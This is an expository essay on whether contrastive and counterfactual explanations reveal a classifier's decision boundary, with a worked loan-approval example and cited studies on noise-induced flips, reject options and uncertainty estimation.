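# Do Contrastive Explanations Reveal a Model's True Decision Boundary in Uncertain, Changing Environments?

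## Decision boundaries, contrastive explanations and faithfulness

A contrastive explanation of an automated decision answers the question "why this outcome rather than that one?" In machine learning, the answer usually describes an altered input, such as "with savings of £10,000 instead of £4,000, the applicant would have got the loan." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using such statements to tell people why an automated system had turned them down and what they might do about it, without disclosing how the system works internally.

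Such a statement also gives information about the model's decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the decision switches. If a change flips the decision, a boundary must lie somewhere between the original input and the altered one. Concluding that the explanation also shows where the boundary runs and how the model treats similar cases requires several assumptions, and some of them fail when data are noisy, when the bank retrains its model or when the economy changes.

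### A score, a threshold and a boundary

Suppose a bank's model uses two facts about a loan applicant, annual income and savings, both in thousands of pounds. The model turns these facts, written x, into a score f(x) = income + 2 × savings, and the bank approves the loan when the score reaches a threshold t = 50. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and savings of £4,000 scores 38, so the bank refuses the loan. The decision boundary is the set of points where f(x) = t. On a chart of income against savings, it is a straight line from an income of £50,000 with no savings to savings of £25,000 with no income.

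Few models in use have boundaries this simple. With twenty features, the boundary is a nineteen-dimensional surface, and it may consist of several disconnected pieces. A decision tree's score changes in jumps, so there may be no applicant who scores exactly the threshold t. The boundary is then wherever the score jumps across t.

A second model, for comparison, gives each applicant a score of 51 − |savings − 11|, again with a threshold of 50. The bank therefore approves anyone whose savings are between £10,000 and £12,000 and refuses everyone else, whatever their income. The boundary is a pair of parallel lines. This is the band model, and the earlier one is the additive model. No bank would deliberately design the band model, but training can produce something like it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026)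 plots the boundary of a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. In that plot, changing a feature far enough flips the decision, and changing it further in the same direction flips it back.

### Why P rather than Q?

Philosophers worked on contrastive questions well before computer scientists did. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, traces the idea to Alan Garfinkel's 1981 discussion of the bank robber Willie Sutton. A journalist asked Sutton why he robbed banks, and he supposedly replied that banks were where the money was. His reply explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed at all.

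The event that happened is the "fact", P, and the alternative is the "foil", Q. Peter Lipton gave the standard account in 1990. To explain why P rather than Q, one cites a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Miller gives the example of an image classifier that labels a picture "crow". Beak, feathers and wings answer the question "why a crow?", but not "why a crow rather than a magpie?", since magpies have them too. A useful answer to the second question cites colouring and wingspan.

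The right explanation changes with the foil, even when the model and the input stay the same. In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with a classifier that predicts occupations from short biographies. The words that explain why it chose "dentist" rather than "accountant" can differ from the words that explain why it chose "dentist" rather than "surgeon".

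Most algorithms choose as the foil whichever other class lies nearest in the model. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) instead used a second model to predict what a person would have answered, and made that prediction the foil. In their experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved participants' skill at the task more than one-sided explanations did. This finding is about learning the task, though, and a foil that suits the listener may not be near the part of the boundary closest to the input.

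### Points, feature sets and weights

Computer scientists have turned the "why not?" question into several different objects, and these carry different information about the boundary.

The most familiar kind of contrastive explanation is the counterfactual, a specific altered input that receives the other outcome. For the refused applicant under the additive model, an income of £30,000 with savings of £10,000 is a counterfactual. So is an income of £42,000 with savings of £4,000.

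Researchers in formal logic define a contrastive explanation as a set of features, without specifying their altered values. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a minimal set of features whose change can flip the decision. This means that when every feature outside the set keeps its original value, at least one combination of values for the features inside it produces a different decision, and no smaller set within it has this property. In the paper's example, a classifier predicts whether a user will read or skip a text. It predicts "reads" for a short text that opens a new thread and comes from a known author, but making the text long changes the prediction to "skips". The set containing only length is therefore a contrastive explanation.

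Under the additive model, income alone is such a set, and so is savings alone. Under the band model, only savings qualifies. The sets don't include amounts, so "savings" means that some level of savings would have flipped the decision, whether that level is £10,000 or £10 million. The features don't have to be raw inputs. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) apply the same definition to concepts such as "harbour" or "forest", which they erase from an image classifier's internal representation to see whether its label changes.

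A local surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one near a single input. The best-known method for building one, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), switches features on and off around the input and fits a linear model to the results, which gives a weight for each feature. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares such surrogates to Newtonian physics because they are good within a certain domain, misleading outside it, and of little use to someone who does not know where the domain ends.

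The band model is a simple example of the problem. Near the refused applicant, its score rises by one point for every extra £1,000 of savings and does not depend on income, so a linear surrogate fitted there will be perfectly accurate in that region. But at savings of £13,000, the surrogate predicts a score of 53 and an approval, while the model's actual score is 49.

A counterfactual avoids this kind of error because it involves no approximation. One can run the altered input through the model and see the result. The drawback, according to Mittelstadt and his co-authors, is that the person receives only one data point, which may not be the one that matters to them.

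### When there are more than two outcomes

If a bank can only approve or refuse, "not refused" means "approved", so any change that removes the fact (refusal) produces the foil (approval). A counterfactual point or a minimal set of features therefore also answers the contrastive question, and many authors use "counterfactual" and "contrastive" interchangeably.

When there is a third possible outcome, "What would have changed the outcome?" and "Why was I refused rather than approved?" can have different answers, because they concern different boundaries. If the bank refers applicants with scores from 44 up to 50 to a loan officer, the refused applicant would be referred with savings of £7,000 but would still need £10,000 to be approved. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) gives a medical example, in which a classifier assigns a patient disease type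 2 and the doctor wants to know the smallest change in test results that would have given type 0, so a change that leads to type 1 doesn't answer the question.

The mathematics is simple for neural networks that end in a linear layer. Such a network turns the input into an internal vector h and computes a score for each class as the product of h with that class's weight vector w. As Jacovi and colleagues point out, the fact outscores the foil exactly when (w_fact − w_foil) · h is greater than zero. Each pair of classes thus has its own dividing surface, on which the weights of every other class have no bearing, and a contrastive question picks out one of these surfaces. (Where some other class scores higher than both, the surface is still there but no decision changes on it.)

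The literature uses "contrastive" and "counterfactual" inconsistently. *ReasonX* (2026) uses "contrastive" throughout because "counterfactual" has a separate meaning in the statistics of causation. Miller, however, argues that most systems that claim to answer "why not?" questions are counterfactual rather than contrastive, because they don't explicitly use the difference between fact and foil. He also notes that these systems mostly ignore the question of why an algorithm gave one output this time and a different one last time. Both of those outcomes really happened, and the cause may just as easily be a change in the model as a change in the input.

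### Searching for the nearest change

An applicant has endless counterfactuals, most of them worthless. (With an income of £5 million she would have got the loan.) The standard approach is to look for the closest one:

minimise d(x, x′) over all inputs x′ for which the decision at x′ differs from the decision at x.

Here x is the original input, x′ the altered one, and d a measure of the distance between them. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an exact solution a "strong" counterfactual; "closest counterfactual" is a plainer name. A weak counterfactual is any input with the other outcome, with no guarantee that it is the nearest. (Logicians use "weak" differently, for a set of features that might still shrink.)

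Most methods deliver weak counterfactuals in practice because they search by trial and improvement. Wachter and colleagues minimise λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where y′ is the target score. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving far from the original input. They raise λ step by step until the score is close enough to y′. The search can get stuck in a local minimum, a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so they start it from several random places and keep the best result.

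The closest counterfactual depends on the choice of d. For the refused applicant under the additive model, three reasonable measures give three different closest counterfactuals.

| Distance measure | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | £32,400 | £8,800 |
| Sum of the changes in pounds | £30,000 | £10,000 |
| Sum of the changes, each divided by the feature's typical spread (£10,000 for income, £2,000 for savings) | £42,000 | £4,000 |

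All three points lie on the same boundary. A person who received only one of them would form a different idea of what matters to the bank depending on which one it was.

Three properties help in judging the result. One is validity, which is whether the proposed change really flips the model's decision. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, ran several popular methods on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets and checked every answer against the model. The method of Wachter and colleagues produced a valid counterfactual in 92% of cases for tree ensembles and 89% for small neural networks. Another method, DiCE, succeeded almost every time.

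Minimality is how close the proposed change is to the smallest change that flips the decision. In the same test on the tree ensembles, Wachter's method altered about 21 features on average, while a minimal set contained about two. The comparison is a little unfair because the method minimises a distance, not the number of features altered, but it shows that a change can be small by one measure and large by another. Even a perfect search may find more than one nearest counterfactual. When Ignatiev and his co-authors measured distance by the number of altered features and listed every nearest counterfactual, the median prediction had 19 and one had 17,697. (For 428 predictions, the listing did not finish within five minutes.) Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, treat this abundance as a basic feature of contrastive explanation and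 ask what could make one counterfactual better than another.

An explanation is plausible if its altered input resembles cases that occur in reality. Wachter and colleagues tested their method on a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and the score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. For one student with a grade average of 3.7, they asked what would have produced an average prediction. Using straight-line distance gave a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. Using a distance that adjusts for the spread of each feature left the grade average unchanged and lowered the exam score from 48 to 32.4.

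A method can keep counterfactuals plausible by accepting only real people. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) uses the nearest case in the training data with a different label. Such a counterfactual is usually not minimal, because the nearest real case tends to lie some way beyond the boundary. It may also be invalid, because if the label comes from the records rather than the model's output, the model might misclassify that case.

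### What "reveals the boundary" can mean

Suppose a method gives the refused applicant a valid counterfactual with an income of £30,000 and savings of £10,000. In what sense does she now know the boundary?

The most modest claim is that she can locate one point on the decision boundary. If her income stays the same, the decision changes from refusal to approval somewhere between savings of £4,000 and £10,000. If the method also proves that this is the closest counterfactual, she knows that no part of the boundary is closer to her. This claim follows entirely from validity and minimality, and Günther and colleagues have proved theorems about how little one such point can rule out on its own.

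A stronger claim is that she knows the boundary's local shape, meaning which way it runs near the crossing and how far the approved region extends. The two loan models differ in this shape, but under the plain sum of changes they have exactly the same closest counterfactual for this applicant, so either bank would give her the same explanation. Yet if her income fell to £28,000 while she saved the £10,000, she would be refused under the additive model and approved under the band model. If she saved £13,000 on an unchanged income, the two decisions would be reversed.

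An explanation must include more than a point to support a claim about the boundary's local shape. It can include a stability region, which is a stated range of inputs around a point within which the decision is known not to change. Günther and colleagues define this region as a box with a lower and an upper limit for every feature and the same decision everywhere inside. Ignatiev and colleagues (2026) define something similar by stating which features must stay fixed.

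Their worked example has three yes-or-no inputs and can be recast as a loan decision. The bank approves anyone who has both a steady job and a savings account, and anyone who has a guarantor. An applicant has only the job. Opening a savings account flips the decision as long as she keeps the job, with or without a guarantor. Finding a guarantor flips it regardless of the other two inputs. The first change guarantees approval for two of the eight possible inputs and the second for four, but the two look equally good as bare counterfactuals because each alters one feature.

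The most ambitious claim, that explanations reveal the whole decision boundary, could hold for a single counterfactual only with the simplest models. In the band model, the decisions near the refused applicant give no indication of the second line at £12,000. Whether many explanations could trace the full boundary depends on how many one can collect and how complicated the model is.

### True of the model, true of the world

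An explanation is faithful if what it states or implies about the model is true. For example, "With savings of £10,000 you would have been approved" is true of the band model, but most people would take it to imply that £13,000 would also have been enough, which is false.

Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, use an older distinction between soundness (accuracy about the particular case) and completeness (how widely the understanding applies). A valid counterfactual is perfectly sound about one input, but its completeness may be close to zero.

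Omissions are also easy to misread. In the law-school experiment, some of the counterfactuals changed a student's race, and Wachter and colleagues treat that as evidence that the prediction depended on race. They warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. Similarly, in the loan example, the counterfactual changes only savings under both models, although income matters a great deal in one and not at all in the other.

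A counterfactual can describe a model accurately without showing how the world works. A model might approve people with larger savings because savers repay their loans, because savings happened to go with repayment in the old data, or because of an error in the records. The counterfactual would be the same in each case. Wachter and colleagues say explicitly that such statements describe what the classifier "believes", and compare this to someone who trusts people more because they are Capricorns. We can report that belief correctly without endorsing astrology. So the applicant may get her loan by raising her savings without becoming more likely to repay it.

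Their definition also holds all other variables constant, though in practice they rarely are. Wachter and colleagues accept that this treats features as independent, but argue that accurate causal models are very hard to build and explain, and that a person checking a file for mistakes does not need one. Their argument seems right for checking a file but much weaker for recourse, meaning advice on what to change to get a different decision, because a person who acts on advice changes several things at once.

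### From one flip to the model's behaviour

Anyone with access to the model can check validity by running the altered input through it. Even if the change flips the decision, concluding that it shows how the model behaves near that input requires five further assumptions.

1. The change is the smallest one. If a smaller change would also have worked, the boundary is closer than the explanation suggests, and the applicant's case was less hopeless than she thinks.

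2. Nearby points behave alike. Günther and colleagues find several beliefs bundled together here: that going further in the same direction keeps the approval, that small changes in other features do no harm, and that similar applicants would get similar advice.

3. The crossing lies where real cases occur. A boundary point at a grade average of −1.6 may be perfectly genuine and still have no bearing on how the model treats any actual student.

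4. The model stays the same. The applicant who spends two years saving will face whatever model the bank is using by then.

5. The world stays the same. The bank has to record her income and savings accurately, and her other circumstances have to hold still while she saves. At the very least she will be two years older, and age may be one of the model's features.

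## Why reliable operation depends on knowing the boundary

A bank that knows how far each applicant is from the decision boundary can predict which decisions a typing error or a rounded salary will flip. It can also send borderline cases to a loan officer and use the distances to choose between two models that make equally few mistakes. A closest counterfactual gives this distance, while a weak one gives only an upper limit on it.

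### How often noise flips a decision

Suppose the boundary is flat, as in the additive model, and the bank's records contain a random error in each feature. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation s. An error parallel to the boundary changes nothing, so only the part that points straight at the boundary matters. That part also has a standard deviation of s, however many features the model uses. For an applicant at distance d, this gives

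chance of a flip = Φ(−d/s),

where Φ(−z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than z standard deviations below the average.

The refused applicant is about £5,400 from the boundary in a straight line. The chance that the decision flips depends on how accurate her records are.

| Typical error in each feature (s) | d/s | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|
| £10,700 | 0.5 | 31% |
| £5,400 | 1 | 16% |
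| £2,700 | 2 | 2.3% |

In *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) extend the formula to several outcomes, counting an error only once even if it crosses two boundaries. Without the formula, they needed about 10,000 noisy copies of each image to get a steady estimate for small image classifiers.

The formula is exact only for flat boundaries. Under the band model, the applicant is £6,000 from the lower line, and with errors of £6,000 the formula again gives 16%. The true figure is about 7%, because the approved band is only £2,000 wide and most errors large enough to reach it overshoot. With errors of £3,000 the formula is much closer, giving 2.3% against a true 1.9%. Han and colleagues prove something similar for quadratic boundaries, where the error from treating the boundary as flat grows with the noise and the curvature.

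The same formula can be used to infer the distance to the boundary from how often noise flips the decision. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) works through a case in which noise of size 0.1 in every pixel value causes errors 1% of the time. If the boundary is flat, the nearest error is only 0.23 away from the original image. In a small colour image of 3,072 numbers, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away. So 99 out of 100 random disturbances of size 5.54 do no harm, while a well-aimed change more than twenty times smaller, known as an adversarial example, flips the decision. Most of the images that Ford and his colleagues tested on real networks lay close to this flat-boundary prediction. An operator who has tested a model only with random noise may therefore think the boundary is much further away than it is.

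Everyday disturbances are also more likely in some directions than in others. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, applied six mild changes to images, including a slight rotation and a little blur. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, JPEG compression moved an image about half as far as brightening it by 10%, yet compression flipped 21.7% of decisions and brightening only 2.8%. The size of a disturbance is therefore a poor guide to whether it will change a decision, unless one also knows whether it points towards the boundary.

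Flips also tend to be concentrated in a minority of cases. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) examines a factory rule that approves a product characteristic when its estimated capability, a measure of how well production stays within tolerance, reaches 1.33. At least half of the 880 characteristics never flipped, but about 8% flipped more than a fifth of the time, and flips became negligible beyond about 0.5 units from the threshold. Disturbing the model instead of the input produces a similar pattern. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), compressing a model changed, on average, 23.4% of the decisions in its least confident fifth and 2.62% of those in its most confident fifth.

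### When to hand over to a person

A model with a reject option can abstain and pass the case to someone else. Researchers had studied the idea by 1970, according to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021). The classical rule is to abstain when the expected loss from a mistake exceeds the loss from abstaining.

Suppose a wrong decision costs the bank £1,000 and a loan officer's review costs £160. A review is then worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 16%. If record errors of £2,700 are the only source of mistakes, a review is worthwhile for every applicant within £2,700 of the boundary, or with a score from about 44 to 56 under the additive model. The referral band in the earlier example, from 44 up to 50, is the lower half of that range.

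The distance to the decision boundary is harder to compute for a neural network, but the margin, the gap between the two highest class scores, can be used instead. Kalita and Singh prove that a disturbance can flip a decision only if the margin is at most √2 times the distance by which the disturbance moves the scores. An operator can therefore measure how far the expected disturbances move the scores on a sample of images, which need no labels, and use the result to set a threshold on the margin. Any new image with a larger margin is treated as safe from flips.

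Kalita and Singh set the threshold so that at most 5% of images could pass the test and still flip. In their results, 23% of images passed, and only 0.02% both passed and flipped. The share that passed ranged from 1.2% to 63.5%, depending on the images and the type of network. The guarantee holds only while new images resemble the sample. They also tried the more obvious approach of disturbing each image and checking whether its label changed. For the convolutional networks they tested, this was worse at identifying mistakes than using the model's confidence, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computing.

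A decision that doesn't flip may still be wrong. One of Kalita and Singh's networks classified only 63% of retinal scans correctly, yet kept its label under 91% of the disturbances. It recognised just 12% of the scans that showed drusen (deposits under the retina). Its mistakes on these scans were as stable as its other decisions, so a handover rule based only on flips would have left most of these mistakes with the machine. The network missed so many cases partly because drusen made up 8% of the training scans but a quarter of the test scans. When Kalita and Singh adjusted for this difference, the share of drusen cases recognised rose from 14% to 53% on average across the networks.

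### Equally accurate models with different boundaries

Accuracy measures the share of test cases that fall on the correct side of the boundary, not how far from it they fall. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy leaves undetermined about the boundary.

The researchers studied classifiers with two parts. An encoder, already trained on a large body of data, turns an image or text into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a classifier head turns the embedding into a score for each class. They kept eight encoders fixed and trained linear heads on top, so the boundary between any two classes was flat in embedding space. The classifiers sorted simple shapes, handwritten digits (MNIST), chest X-rays, film reviews, and film posters paired with plot summaries.

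To measure how easily decisions flip, they ran the same search on every model. It starts at the embedding of a test case and uses the class with the second-highest score as the foil. It then moves in small steps that raise the foil's score, staying within a fixed radius of the start, and stops when the label changes or the steps run out. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the label changes. The search produces weak counterfactuals and can miss a nearby boundary, because its steps are chosen only to raise the foil's score, while the direct route would also lower the current class's score.

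They also measured two properties of each starting point z. The first-order distance to the boundary is

distance ≈ |g(z)| / ‖∇g(z)‖,

where g is the gap between the two highest scores and ‖∇g‖ is how fast that gap changes per unit of movement in the steepest direction. The loan example works in the same way: the refused applicant is 12 points short, and the shortfall shrinks by at most 2.24 points per £1,000, which gives £5,400. For a curved boundary this is an estimate, but for a linear head it is the exact distance to the boundary with the foil. The other property, local data support, is the distance from z to the twentieth-nearest real example of the foil class. A short distance means strong support.

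For each task, they compared the two encoders whose accuracy was closest.

| Task | Encoders | Accuracy gap | Flip-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | ResNet-50, ViT | 0.01 | 65 points |
| Shapes | ResNet-50, ViT | 0.01 | 53 points |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet-50, ViT | 0.01 | 27 points |
| Film reviews | BERT, RoBERTa | 0.00 | 19 points |
| Posters with plots | CLIP, SigLIP2 | 0.02 | 15 points |

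On the handwritten digits, two models that differed by one percentage point in accuracy differed by 65 points in how often a small movement changed the label. These gaps call for some caution because all the encoders on a task shared the same search radius, although each encoder has its own scale. One unit of movement may be a large change in one embedding space and a small one in another. The ranking of models stayed broadly the same when the researchers varied the radius, but they still applied each radius to every encoder.

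Changing only the classifier head avoids this problem, because the embeddings stay the same. The researchers first compared heads that differed only in their random starting weights. With BERT on the film reviews, these heads had the same accuracy to two decimal places, but their flip rates differed by up to 33 points. The largest spread was 59 points, on the posters, where accuracy differed by 0.02, while one encoder on the chest X-rays had a spread of only 6 points. Linear heads trained for long enough should reach nearly the same boundary wherever they start, so much of the spread presumably comes from stopping training early, which is common practice. The researchers also varied the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights, which changed the average distance to the boundary, and with it the flip rate, but had little effect on accuracy.

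A search for a contrastive explanation might find an easy change that would reverse the decision on an applicant under one head but no nearby change under another, even though the bank has no reason to prefer either head on accuracy. The explanation describes whichever head the bank happened to keep, and the same problem arises whenever the bank retrains.

Gemou and colleagues sorted the searches by how they ended. A flip, meaning a change of label, was supported if the search ended close to real examples of the new class and unsupported if few such examples were nearby. The remaining searches produced no flip within the allowed radius and number of steps, which was more common on the chest X-rays. Models with more flips overall also had more supported flips. The researchers take this as evidence that success depends on reaching supported regions, but the same pattern would appear if unsupported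 flips were rare.

Distance to the boundary predicted the flip rate far better than accuracy did. With linear heads and a fixed radius, that is close to automatic. It is more informative that adding local data support improved the predictions further. In one example, the ordinary search failed to turn an 8 into a 3, while a search drawn towards real 3s succeeded. (It also used a rescaled step size and radius, so the pull towards real examples may not deserve all the credit.)

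Whether a high flip rate is good depends on the job. A factory would want its inspection camera to have boundaries far from ordinary products, so that a change in lighting doesn't flip its decisions. A refused applicant would prefer an approved region that is close and contains many people like her. The experiments all move embeddings, not inputs, so they can't show that a flip corresponds to any X-ray or review that someone could produce.

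### Far from the boundary, far from the data

An applicant with an income of £5 million scores over 5,000 under the additive model. No plausible error in the records could reverse her approval. But if the bank has never lent to anyone earning more than £200,000, its data contain no evidence about whether such people repay.

Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty about the outcome that remains however much data one collects. If half of all applicants with a certain income and savings repay and half do not, more records of the same kind will not help to tell them apart. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more records would reduce it. A short distance to the boundary suggests aleatoric uncertainty, at least where there is enough data to place the boundary correctly. An input far from the boundary can have high or low epistemic uncertainty. *Classification with Reject Option*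 (2025) accordingly separates ambiguity rejection, usually for inputs close to the boundary, from novelty rejection, for inputs in regions with little or no training data.

A model's confidence does not reliably fall as inputs move away from the training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers pushes the confidence of a ReLU network, a very common type of neural network, towards 100%. The proof requires only a mild condition on the weights. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear within each, so the growing input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There the gap between the highest score and the rest grows without limit. A reject option based on confidence will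 not catch these cases. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded, but it can apply to inputs such as income that have no upper limit.

Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, give an example in which one of the two uncertainties is low where the other is high. A model predicts a number from an input x. Most inputs lie near 0, but the outcomes are least noisy around x = −8. With a rejection cost of 1, the classical rule abstains near 0 and predicts only between about −12.7 and −3.3, where fewer than one input in a thousand falls. That rule is right for someone who knows the true distribution, but a model trained on ten examples would be predicting almost exactly where it has no data. Franc and Paplham propose abstaining when the expected regret is too high, where regret is the gap in performance between the trained model and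 the best possible one. Their rule predicts near the training examples and abstains far from them.

In practice, a common way to separate the two is to train several models and compare their answers. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* uses the trees of a random forest and measures uncertainty by entropy H, which for two outcomes is 0 bits for a certain prediction and 1 bit for an even split:

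total uncertainty = H(average of the models' predictions)

aleatoric uncertainty = average of H(each model's prediction)

epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric.

Suppose ten models each give an applicant a 50% chance of repaying. Total and aleatoric uncertainty are both 1 bit, and epistemic uncertainty is 0. If instead five models give her a 100% chance and five give her a 0% chance, total uncertainty is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, so it puts her on the boundary each time and can't distinguish between them. However, this method can underestimate epistemic uncertainty. If all ten models extrapolate in the same way to an income of £5 million, their predictions will agree, and the estimate of epistemic uncertainty will be close to zero.

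### Choosing or withholding an explanation

*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* uses this separation to decide what explanation to give. When epistemic uncertainty is high, the system withholds the usual explanation and reports that the model lacks training data for such a case. Otherwise, it offers a counterfactual if aleatoric uncertainty is high, since a case with the other outcome should be close by. If both are low, it lists the features that mattered most, because such lists tend to be more stable where the classes are well separated.

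The evidence for counterfactuals comes from ten tabular datasets. When aleatoric uncertainty was estimated from nearby training cases, more uncertain cases tended to have closer counterfactuals in all ten, with rank correlations from −0.45 to −0.89. These correlations are less impressive than they look because the two measures are bound to be related. A counterfactual here is the nearest training case with a different label, and the uncertainty estimate is high when neighbouring cases have mixed labels. With the random-forest estimate, which doesn't use neighbours directly, the correlations were mostly weaker, and on two datasets they had the opposite sign.

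Withholding explanations also has a drawback. "With an income of £40,000 instead of £5 million, you would have been refused" may be true of the model, and an auditor looking for strange behaviour might want to know it. The lack of data undermines only the conclusions about the world that someone might draw from the model. It seems better to give the counterfactual with a warning, unless the reader is likely to act on it.

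Either policy needs a trustworthy estimate of epistemic uncertainty, but current methods vary in how accurately they estimate it. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) used the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated the outcomes, so that the true uncertainties were known. Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty, but only 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. The estimates of the two were often more strongly correlated with each other than the true values were. These results cover only models that predict numbers.

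For classifiers, *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the two estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10. It also cites a later argument that some correlation is to be expected, because noisy cases are often also hard to learn. There is no settled way to pick the best method, since *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) finds that the usual tests rank the methods differently.

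Estimates of epistemic uncertainty can miss cases that are unfamiliar only in how their features combine. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on the chemistry of white wines and checked whether these estimates would pick out red ones. Red wines as a group lie far from white ones, and the best methods separated them almost perfectly. The researchers then compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, so that the reds stood out by their combinations of features. In this comparison, the two methods that had tracked true uncertainty best did little better than chance. A bank could face the same difficulty with an applicant whose income and savings are each ordinary but form a combination that doesn't appear in its records.

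## What one counterfactual says about the boundary

A refused loan applicant who is given a closest counterfactual learns the model's decision for many inputs besides her own and the counterfactual, because every input closer to hers than the counterfactual must also lead to a refusal. These inputs fill a disc around hers if there are two features, or a ball if there are more.

### The direction of the boundary

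If the boundary is smooth, she can also work out which way it runs at the crossing. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, proved that the straight line from an input to its closest counterfactual meets any differentiable boundary at a right angle. A ball growing around the input first touches the boundary at the closest counterfactual. Because the two surfaces touch there without crossing, they share a tangent plane, and a ball's tangent plane is perpendicular to its radius, which here is the line from the input to the counterfactual.

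For example, let the input be (0, 0) and its closest counterfactual (3, 4), where the two numbers are the values of features a and b. The distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so no change smaller than 5 flips the decision. The tangent is the line through (3, 4) at a right angle to the direction of travel:

3a + 4b = 25.

This means that near the crossing, a gain in b makes up for a small loss in a if the gain is three-quarters as large as the loss.

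When the search minimised the plain sum of the changes, both banks' models gave the refused applicant the same counterfactual. Under straight-line distance, the additive model's closest counterfactual raises her income by £2,400 and her savings by £4,800, the same 1 to 2 ratio as the weights in its score. The band model's closest counterfactual raises only her savings. An applicant who knew that the shortest change meets the boundary at a right angle could therefore tell the two models apart, but she still wouldn't learn of the band model's upper limit at £12,000.

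The tangent is accurate only near the point of contact, and the counterfactual doesn't indicate how near. In the example, the boundary must stay outside the disc of radius 5. Three units along the tangent from (3, 4), the boundary can still lie up to one unit from the tangent on the input's side, or any distance from it on the other side.

Decision trees have boundaries with corners, where there is no tangent. Suppose a tree approves anyone with an income of at least £40,000 and savings of at least £10,000. For an applicant with £30,000 and £4,000, the closest counterfactual is the corner. If she drew a line through the corner, at a right angle to the line connecting it to her current position, she would expect approval with an income of £47,000 and no savings, but the tree would refuse her. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at edges. The tangent is exact on a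 flat piece, but the applicant can't see where the piece ends.

Many tools also forbid changes to features such as age. They find the closest counterfactual only among inputs with the applicant's present age, so the ball shrinks to the slice at that age. The bank might approve someone a year older with the same income and savings.

### One boundary, several closest counterfactuals

Both the ball and the right angle depend on how one measures distance. Suppose the boundary in the example really is the straight line 3a + 4b = 25, and the search minimises the total change, |a| + |b|, rather than straight-line distance. Each unit of b contributes 4 towards the required 25 and each unit of a only 3, so changing b alone requires the least total change. The closest counterfactual is (0, 6.25), with a total change of 6.25, compared with 7 at (3, 4). One could also minimise the largest change in any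 single feature.

| What the search minimises | Closest counterfactual | Region with no flip |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | (3, 4) | Disc of radius 5 |
| Total change | (0, 6.25) | Diamond with its corners 6.25 from the input |
| Largest single change | (3.57, 3.57) | Square reaching 3.57 in each direction |

As in the earlier loan example, each row suggests a different reason for the same decision.

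The three counterfactuals also differ in how much they show about the boundary's direction. Only one straight line passes through (3, 4) without entering the disc, so that counterfactual fixes the slope. The diamond touches the boundary at a corner, (0, 6.25), and many other lines pass through that point without entering the diamond. If one of those lines were the boundary, a would make no difference to the decision, and if another were, a would count as much as b. Minimising the total change is popular because it tends to alter few features, which keeps explanations short, but the person learns less about the features that stay the same.

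Even straight-line distance depends on the units. If someone records a in units a tenth of the size, every change in a looks ten times larger, and the closest counterfactual moves to about (0.05, 6.22) in the original units. The line to it meets the boundary at a right angle only on a chart drawn in the new units.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds that existing distance-based methods share one definition but differ in the distance measure they use. The choice of measure also affects how hard a counterfactual is to compute. For models that classify an input by its nearest neighbours in the training data, *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) finds the closest counterfactual under straight-line distance with a convex program, a kind of problem that computers solve efficiently. Under total change, it needs a mixed-integer program, which is usually much harder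 to solve.

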